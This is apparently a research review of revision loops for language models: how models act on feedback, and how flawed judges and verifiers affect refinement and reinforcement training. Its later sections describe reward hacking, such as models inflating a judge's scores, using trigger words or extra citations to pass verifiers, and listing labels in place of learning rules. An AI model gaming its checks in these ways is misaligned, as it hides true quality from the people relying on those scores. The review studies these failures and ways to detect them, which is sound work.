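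Jiang, Liu and colleagues continued 144 failed runs from six of the smaller models to round 32. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of room in the prompt.

### The same drafts with different revisers

A model might do well at revision only because its first drafts are easier to fix. To test this, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and three other models revise the same drafts on 240 exact-length cases.

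| Other model | Llama revises the other model's drafts | Other model revises its own drafts | Other model revises Llama's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% | 12.9% |

Llama solved 76.2% of cases from its own drafts, so it leads by at least 42 points regardless of where the draft came from, which means the first drafts can't explain the gap.

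The prompt format may explain some of these failures. Each model used its own chat template, and in a separate test, Llama's success on exact-length tasks fell from 79% to 48% when the same dialogue was given as plain text. That test didn't include the other three models, so we don't know how much they depend on their templates. Even so, Llama's 48% with plain text is well above what any of the other three achieved with the format they were trained on.

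### Edits that are too small, too large or missing

Suppose a draft has 112 words, the target is 100, and the feedback is to remove 12. If the model removes 7, the next request is to remove 5. If it removes 20, the next request is to add 8. If it removes 30, the draft has 82 words and the error has grown from 12 to 18. With e for the current error and Δ for the change in word count, an edit helps only if

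|e + Δ| < |e|

If a draft is 12 words over its target length, any cut of fewer than 24 words brings it closer. If the word count doesn't change, the model gets the same request again.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured these responses by giving ten models the same drafts and changing only the target, so the requests ranged from removing 50 words to adding 50. The table shows two models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. An edit can count in two columns, because a cut in the right direction can overshoot the target by enough to increase the error.

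| Model | Right direction | Error grew | Word count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, before tuning | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, after tuning | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

After tuning, Qwen3 8B increases the error less often than Llama does, but in the full loop it solved 9.6% of exact-length cases against Llama's 79.4%. A likely reason is that an edit that doesn't change the count wastes the round, while even a bad edit produces a new draft and a new request. Qwen3 32B tends to cut too much and add too little. Gemma 2 9B's typical edit is close to the requested size, but it solved only 29.6% of cases because a text that is one word off still fails.

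Models can fail this way even when their internal activations encode the request. Simple classifiers trained on the untuned Llama's activations could tell whether the draft was too long or too short 90% of the time, although that model edits in the right direction less than a third of the time. The classifiers' accuracy isn't surprising, because the direction is given in the prompt, but it suggests that the problem lies in carrying out the edit. Classifiers identified the size of the requested change less accurately from the untuned model's activations (62.5%) than from the tuned model's (85.4%).

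These response patterns also appeared on new texts, but they predict poorly what happens in a real loop. Predicting each edit in the loop from the model's own pattern cut the average error by 11% compared with using a pattern shared by all models. For six of nine models, predicting no change was even more accurate.

### Why failed runs return to earlier drafts

Most failed runs repeat an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 85% of failures on exact-length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. About 50–70% of failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row, and another 8–14% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts.

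The smaller models may keep producing the same draft because the prompt includes their old drafts, which they can copy. After a few repeats, the history consists largely of the same text. These models always picked the most probable next token, so the same prompt would give the same draft, but that alone can't explain the repetition because the prompt grows every round.

To test whether the dialogue history makes models repeat drafts, Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and its feedback. Removing the history raised the share of runs with a new next draft by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 9 to 18 of 83 runs for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. In a smaller test on 60 GLM runs, the next draft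 was new in 10% of runs with the full history, 25% with the last two exchanges, 52% with the last one and 67% with none. At most 5% of runs succeeded in any of these conditions.

For some models and tasks, removing the history made repetition more likely, by up to 61 points. Much of this increase comes from the experiment's design. When the first revision copied the first draft, deleting the history recreated the prompt that had produced the copy, and 199 of 209 such runs copied the draft again. With those runs excluded, removing the history made a new draft more likely in seven of nine combinations of model and task.

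So the history helps to cause repetition, but repetition is only part of why runs fail. Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 5% as high for runs with the most repetition as for runs with none, after adjusting for the size of the remaining error. Heavy repetition is therefore a useful warning sign for anyone running a loop. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, because a request the model can't carry out would lead to both.

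### Critiques written with the answer in view

Feedback on word count is unusual because it specifies the whole correction. On a reasoning problem, the reviser needs an explanation. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution, and wrote critiques describing the mistakes. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in a critique. Llama and Claude 3.7 models then tried again, up to ten times, on nine tasks.

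Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the accuracy of an ideal model that used all its feedback. The best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below on GPQA. Better feedback did help. For example, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with critiques, compared with 46.7% when it learned only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems out of 30.

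The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the task, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the critique was clear and accurate but Claude 3.7 didn't use it. Human annotators checked a sample of o4-mini's labels and agreed with 96% of them. Bad critiques accounted for most of the rest of the unsolved questions, and for up to 31% of all unsolved questions on one task.

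Many of these failures may come from inability rather than resistance, since a model can follow a critique and still be unable to do the next step. When the task was to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules, no model scored above 20%. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of resistance. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by the fourth attempt. Yet with "wrong" as the only feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached only about 86% after ten rounds.

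Forcing the model to vary its answers helped somewhat. Raising the temperature each round made little difference by itself. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried worked better but still fell short of the target. The researchers found no link between failure to correct an answer and the model's confidence, the length of its reasoning or how well known the subject was. Different models persistently failed on different questions.

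### Naming the missing items

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from feedback. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The researchers gave 34 models four chances to revise, either unaided or with a list of the items they had missed.

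| Model | First answer | After unaided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

These models could make most of the corrections once the feedback identified what was missing. When it included only half of the checklist items, they generally fixed those and not the others.

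However, some of the gain comes from giving the model the requirements only after its first answer, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in one of Self-Refine's tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it got the whole checklist at that point, with no indication of which items it had missed. Most of the checklists also came from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the solution. That would help explain why guided revision looks much easier here than in *Feedback Friction*, where the answer stayed hidden.

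Models often fail to fix a problem even after a user points it out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports results for complaints from real conversations. A large model resolved 70% of users' issues without seeing the feedback and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

### A loop that always reached acceptance

The SysMLv2 loop, which turns English descriptions into formal engineering models, had no failures. LaVoie and colleagues ran four language models on 151 descriptions each. The checking tool accepted 51% of the 604 first drafts, 84% after one revision, 94% after two and all of them after seven.

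Even here, the revisers sometimes did not act on correct feedback. Of 1,502 errors the tool reported, 240 were still there in the next draft, and in 155 of those cases the tool flagged exactly the same code. The loop recovered because it continued, and the next revision usually fixed the error.

The task is also easier in two ways. An undefined name or a wrong type can often be fixed without changing the rest of the text, whereas any edit can break a word-count requirement. And the checker doesn't compare the result with the description, so a reviser could remove an error by deleting the part that caused it. LaVoie and colleagues didn't test whether the accepted models were faithful to the description.

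The table compares these loops by fix rate, the share of failing drafts that each revision fixed, calculated from the published success rates. The last row is from *EvidenT* (2026), where GPT-5-mini repaired software packages that wouldn't build, using the output of each new build as feedback.

| Task and reviser | First revision | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysMLv2, four models together | 68% | 64% | 68% |
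| Exact length, GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 45% | 58% |
| Exact length, Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| Lexical, Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Package repair, GPT-5-mini | 29% | 21% | 19% |

On exact-length tasks, the success rate on unsolved cases rises over successive revisions, probably because even an edit that misses the target length tends to bring the text closer to it. On lexical tasks and package repair, the rate falls, as we would expect if the easier cases are solved first. If Llama had kept its initial rate on lexical tasks through all eight revisions, it would have solved about 72% of them instead of 51%.

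Sometimes the reviser lacks a fact that the feedback doesn't supply. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) describes this problem in code that configures cloud services. GPT-4o passed the checks within two attempts on 83% of tasks and used up all four attempts on 16%. A typical persistent error was an invented setting name, which the validator correctly rejected without supplying the right one.

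### Harder tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored nearly perfectly on constraints that a patient person could satisfy. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six slightly older models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on much harder problems. The models could resubmit up to 999 times. In one condition they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other they were told only that it had been saved. A run counted as solved if any submission was right, so the comparison measures only how much the verdicts helped the models find a correct answer.

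| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no verdicts | Gain with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repository tasks) | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. With verdicts, the models ended at about 50% on Humanity's Last Exam and 65–70% on the other three benchmarks, so a large share of their answers were still marked wrong. Some of those answers were probably correct, because a small model graded Humanity's Last Exam and many tests in the original SWE-Bench Pro were faulty. Newer models would presumably score higher.

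Formal proofs avoid that problem, but correct feedback on them sometimes led to worse results than no feedback. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), DeepSeek-Prover solved 34 of 137 problems when it tried again from scratch, but only 12 when its prompt contained the failed proof and the correct error message. A Qwen model solved 45 of 167 problems from scratch and 40 with the failed proof and error message. The fix rate can therefore be lower than the success rate of a fresh attempt even if every verdict is right, because the prompt also contains the failed draft, which may keep the model too close to its first attempt.

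## What happens when outputs are optimised against the judge

A reviser that follows a learned judge closely can make changes that raise the judge's score without improving the draft. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the usual pattern, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality rises at first and then falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that this can happen whether a system chooses among drafts, rewrites a prompt or retrains the model.

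### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the draft is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on something else about the task or the draft, such as its length.

Suppose 40 of 50 long drafts are correct, but only 10 of 50 short ones are. One judge gives the wrong verdict on any draft with probability 0.2. Another accepts every long draft and rejects every short one. Both have f = r = 0.2, so they would appear equally good in a test on these drafts.

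Suppose each round replaces the rejected drafts with copies of the accepted ones. This is roughly what happens when developers train a model on its own accepted outputs.

| Round | Random judge: correct | Random judge: accepts | Length judge: correct | Length judge: accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 80% | 100% |

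The random judge multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by (1 − r)/f = 4 every round. A perfect judge would reach 100% in one round, so the random judge's errors only slow the process down. The length judge multiplies the odds by 4 once, and after that they never change. Every remaining draft is long, so the length judge's false-accept rate has risen from 0.2 to 1 and its discrimination has fallen from 0.6 to 0. Its results still look better, because it accepts 100% of the drafts while the random judge accepts 79%.

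Accuracy can also fall. Suppose a reviser pads the 50 short drafts from the original set, fixes none of them, and breaks one of the ten that were correct. The length judge then accepts all 100 drafts, up from 50, but only 49 are correct, down from 50. The random judge would accept only about a fifth of the wrong drafts after the same padding.

Some systematic errors are harmless if the judge is only used to pick the best draft. Wahi gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score, which still ranks the drafts correctly. But a loop that stops at a fixed score would stop too early with this judge.

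### Essays that improve only for the judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, looked for this effect in a single loop, using 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge, both with the same rubric. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay out of ten and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities then scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

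With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or got worse.

Pan and colleagues also used a judge outside the loop. It was the same model with the same rubric, but it read one essay at a time and had no record of earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the human ones.

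That result makes their explanation harder to accept. They suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that the revisions drift towards essays that both misjudge. But the outside judge was also the same model, and it didn't overrate the essays. At least part of the inflation probably came from the conversation itself. For example, a judge that can see its advice was followed may raise the score whether or not the essay improved.

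The effect of context is also hard to explain. The author and the judge each had either one or three earlier rounds in context. When they had the same number, the gap between the judge and the human graders was clear, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they had different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. A judge that simply rewarded its own advice should have done so in both cases. Each setting had only 23 essays, so the difference may be partly chance.

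GPT-4 inflated its scores less than the other model did, and the human scores for its essays were rising by the end. Both models are now old, and two models are too few to show how score inflation changes with model strength.

### Gains that another measure doesn't confirm

A judge can have the same effect on a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop that revised the instructions of a defect-finding system. One revision added an instruction to use the judge's preferred vocabulary in explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in reporting defects didn't change. Such a change does more damage than one bad draft because the prompt shapes every later output.

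The same project tuned its judge on a small set of examples until 80% of its verdicts matched human labels exactly, but only 51.9% matched on the full set. A judge can therefore be overfitted to its tuning examples before anyone optimises outputs against it.

In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a loop writes English test questions and revises them against a model judge. An independent judge agreed with that judge's accept-or-reject verdicts only slightly more than chance would predict (κ ≈ 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The loop's pass rate therefore isn't a reliable estimate of question quality. The low κ doesn't prove that many questions were bad, because κ can be low when both judges accept nearly everything. A comparison between question formats was more robust, and the difference was larger with the independent judge.

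*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the essay experiment, with exact answers in place of human graders. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer school-level maths problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false-accept rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91, and discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

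When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the right answer instead, the acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by three points. So the problem came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of them before training and 92% after. A panel of three judges from different families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 44% before and 55% after. In the essay experiment, by contrast, a fresh judge was enough to expose the inflated scores. This is probably because Zhou's training changed the answers themselves, whereas much of the change in the essay loop was in how the judge scored the essays.

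The possible damage depends on how often the model is wrong. With A for the acceptance rate and Q for accuracy, the overstatement is

A − Q = f(1 − Q) − rQ

which can't exceed 1 − Q. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

Changing the order of the judge's work nearly removed the problem. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when it had to redo each problem with the proposed answer in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-accept rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. That error rate was about 7% here, because the judge could solve most of the problems that the restricted model got wrong. The method would be less protective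 on problems the judge can't solve, and it needs answers that are easy to compare.

### Training on noisy verdicts

Training a model on feedback affects how it handles every later task. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If all the answers to a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from it.

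Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and reversed some of the test results. In the main experiment, they selected each group of answers with probability p and reversed every result in the selected groups. This reverses the update from those groups, so the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2p and keeps the correct direction as long as p is below one half.

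The final score was 89.0% without noise. It stayed within a point of that with up to 20% noise, was about two points lower with 30%, and fell substantially with 40%. The confidence interval at 20% extends to a loss of almost three points, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have found a general threshold. Reversing the results for individual programs seemed to do more harm than reversing them for whole groups, though the researchers ran few repetitions. At 10% noise, the best scores were 86.4% with individual reversals and 89.1% with group reversals, compared with 90.0% without noise.

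*Rate or Fate?* reaches a similar conclusion in theory. If the errors are random and J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out and noise mainly affects how quickly this happens. If J is zero, training makes no progress, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

These results don't cover a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise whenever a problem came up again, so no particular wrong program was consistently rewarded. They also tried replacing the tests with a model that predicted the test results, whose errors needn't be random. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller verifier, true performance then declined while the verifier's scores rose. There was only one run with each, but the run with the smaller verifier looks much more like over-optimisation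 than harmless noise.

Wrong reference answers are another error that persists. Zhu and Kang (2026) found that earlier claims of successful training on entirely wrong labels relied on data that still included correct labels. After they cleaned the data, training on wrong labels did serious harm, and the algorithms meant to tolerate noise did no better than the basic method.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

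Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always determine the right answer, and built particular errors into the verifier. The table shows the models' accuracy on new problems after training.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
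| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain coding word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejects mostly delayed improvement, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But in the revision loop that keeps rechecking its drafts, false rejects do more damage than false accepts.

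Systematic false accepts were much worse than random ones. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false-accept rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. This is the same plateau as in the length judge example.

The two trigger words led to different outcomes because the models learned different habits along with them. The models could add the polite word to a correct solution, but the coding word led them to imitate a program and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measured this by checking whether, before training, answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse, and those that went with better answers led to a plateau.

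The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how much it would harm the results. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer false accepts at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The model also has to be able to exploit an error. When the verifier accepted any answer within a set length range, this usually caused only a delay, and the false-accept rate stayed below 0.3. Wide ranges, and ranges near the length the model would have settled on anyway, did more harm. The length judge in the example is easier to exploit because it accepts any answer that is long enough.

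So the two papers mostly don't conflict. Egashira and colleagues also found that models tolerate random noise, although OLMo's 13-point loss from random false rejects shows that a delay can reduce final performance when training has a fixed length. Their strongest results come from artificial errors that apply to every problem, and real verifiers may have fewer flaws that are this easy to learn. Using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten removed most of the loss in the plateau cases, but preventing a collapse required using it in one step out of two.

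### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic flaws while still being able to compute the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. This gave 124,416 possible cases, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true reward was high if the explanation cited those features and few others.

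They trained the model for 150 steps with either the exact reward or one of seven flawed verifiers. Before training, its explanations scored 0.731 on new sets of rules. The table shows the true score after training, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
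| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features as cited or uncited | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

When the verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough, it gave a final score of 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. Citing extra features can never make an explanation insufficient, so the model learned to cite more of them. The verifier that checked only for missing features had the same weakness. With the verifier that checked only the decision, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, because almost every answer already had the right decision and the rewards in those steps were identical.

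The table shows more harm from noise than Arunkumar and colleagues suggest when they describe it as diluting what the model learns. Misreading 15% of features left the model worse than before training and did about as much damage as the verifier that rewarded extra citations. With ten features, that error rate corrupted about 80% of the explanations. Developers would see an important difference, though, because the noisy verifier's scores ended below the true ones, whereas the verifier that rewarded extra citations gave near-perfect scores.

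The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm because they still ranked explanations almost correctly. To measure this before training, the researchers gave each verifier pairs of explanations and recorded how often it preferred the worse one. They call this rate the selection error, s. With u for the share of training steps in which the rewards differed, the loss relative to exact training roughly followed

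loss ≈ β × s × u

The constant β, from a formula fitted after the original runs, was 1.81 for verifiers that tended to score too high and 0.77 for those that tended to score too low. In a second implementation, both constants were smaller, at 0.57 and 0.18, but β was still higher for the verifiers that tended to score too high.

Training against the verifier that rewarded extra citations also lowered true quality in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original run, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. The evidence for the language-model judge is weaker still, because it comes from a single run in which the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited. It doesn't show that a judge of essays or proofs would be equally safe. All the training used one narrow type of task and models of at most 4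 billion parameters.

### Leaky test suites

Test suites make systematic errors too, since a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this damages training and registered the main analysis in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks, using two different sets of tests for the rewards, with five runs for each set. One was the original set, with about three tests per task, and the other was a separate set with about 105 per task.

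The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But the model trained on those tests was only 0.2 points worse on new tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.4 points better to 0.7 points worse. Two other small models gave similar results.

This may be partly because each gap in the tests helped on only one task. The trigger words in the arithmetic experiment worked on every problem, so the model could always get the reward by learning a single habit. Here, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training mainly rewarded existing errors and didn't teach new ones.

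Training raised the pass rate on new tasks from the same collection by only 2 to 3 points, so even a loss of 0.7 points would be a sizeable share of the gain. Larger models and longer training could give a different result.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports a case where the verifier had the same gap on every task. Models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether their output gave the right labels. After training, the models stopped looking for rules and instead listed each example's label.

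### What the training record can't show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so all its errors are false accepts. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), and it falls when

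p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

If the share of answers the judge accepts rises from 60% to 70%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, then the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 48% to 42%.

Wrong answers can also reinforce themselves, because the more common they are among accepted answers, the more they influence the next update. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

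Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers. In one case both are correct, and in another one of them is wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training proceeds the same way and leaves the same record. More data from that verifier doesn't help. Detecting the problem requires information about correctness from another source, such as an audit of some of the accepted answers.

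They demonstrated this with a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct. The collapse is much more extreme than one would expect in practice, because the researchers had first trained the model on examples of the error and put a misleading hint in every prompt. But the proof doesn't depend on that setup.

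### Convergence to the verifier's beliefs

Some developers use a verifier to filter a model's outputs and retrain the model on what remains. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when developers repeat this many times, using linear regression, where the aim is to estimate unknown coefficients, θ*. The verifier has its own central estimate, θ_c, and accepts data points that are close enough to θ_c's predictions. Each round generates new data from the current estimate, keeps the accepted points and fits a new estimate to them.

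They proved that the estimate after k rounds, θ_k, satisfies

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted points per round grows without limit, the noise term goes to zero and the estimate converges to θ_c. It reaches the truth only if the verifier's central estimate is exactly right. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change where it ends.

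Optimising against an inaccurate verifier can look like success at first. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, the model starts at 8, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's value. Ignoring noise, the estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and so on towards 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1, although every round is an improvement by the verifier's standard. The model still ends up closer to the true value than it started, but a model that started at 10.2 would end up further away.

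Yi and colleagues started with an image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds. It improved early and then levelled off. With a strong verifier, it came fairly close to the quality of a model trained on all 60,000 images, while weaker verifiers made it level off early or get worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off, but its filter compared each summary with a human-written reference, so that experiment doesn't test what happens when a language model learns from a biased judge.

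## When to stop, which draft to keep, and how to combine judges with checkers

Someone who has to use an imperfect judge can limit the harm from its errors by choosing when to stop revising and which draft to keep. An exact checker helps with both choices, even if it covers only part of what the user wants.

### Revising only while it is likely to help

Wu and colleagues turn the fixed point a/(a + b) into a stopping rule. If P is the probability that the current draft is correct, one more revision changes that probability on average by

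a(1 − P) − bP

where a is the fix rate and b is the break rate. This is positive only when P is below a/(a + b), so the loop revises below that value and otherwise stops. The judge's error rates don't move the threshold, but they determine how well anyone can estimate P.

The estimate starts from the share of first drafts that are correct. The judge then votes M times on the draft and accepts it S times. By Bayes' rule, if the votes are independent,

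odds after = odds before × ((1 − r)/f)^S × (r/(1 − f))^(M − S)

In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, 70% of first drafts were correct, f was 0.364 and r was 0.177. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by 2.26, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.28. If the judge accepts a draft in four of eight votes, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.37, so P falls from 70% to 27%. The reviser had a = 0.320 and b = 0.786, which puts the threshold at 29%. P is below the threshold, so the loop revises the draft, though the expected gain is only 2.4 percentage points. If the judge accepted the draft in five of the eight votes, P would be 75% and the loop would stop.

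In another test, the reviser almost never broke a correct draft (a = 0.423, b = 0.020), so the threshold was 95%. A draft with six of eight votes was about 92% likely to be correct in that test, so the rule would still revise it. No fixed number of votes would suit both tests.

Wu and colleagues estimated a and b from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after a revision. They estimated f and r without labels, by fitting the vote counts as a mixture of two groups of drafts, one with a higher acceptance rate. This works only if the judge's votes on the same draft vary, so a deterministic judge's error rates must be estimated from labelled drafts.

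### Tests of the stopping rule

These tests used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In most tests, the reviser also worked from an altered copy of the problem, as in Wu and colleagues' example of the ten-minute charge. The table shows final accuracy with eight votes per draft and up to five revisions. The first five rows use GSM8K problems. The last column shows accuracy under a keep-best rule with a margin, explained below.

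| Test | J | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Keep-best with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, problems unaltered | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, problems altered | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, problems altered | 0.23 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, problems altered | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
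| Llama 3 8B, problems altered | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 0.07 | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The paper's main result is the rule's 60.6-point lead over five forced revisions in the second row. This is a weak comparison, because forced revision ignores the verdicts and sends every draft to a reviser that has the wrong problem. Even a much better verifier can't protect correct drafts if the loop ignores its verdicts. With J at about 0.8, five forced revisions still lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 72.7% to 9.7%.

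In the second row, the rule scored 2.2 points higher than no revision, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 4.8. Simply stopping once most votes were acceptances scored 69.0%. The rule avoided nearly all the harm but didn't clearly improve on leaving the drafts alone. In the first row, where revision helped, stopping early lost 3 of the 13.5 points available.

In the second row, the rule did worse when Wu and colleagues gave it the true rates (69.4%) than when it used estimates (72.2%). The estimated false-accept rate was about 0.19 too low, so the rule gave each acceptance too much weight and stopped the loop sooner. Stopping sooner probably helped because later revisions were worse than the first-round rates implied. If the rates had stayed constant, accuracy under forced revision would have levelled off at about 29%, but it fell to 11.6%.

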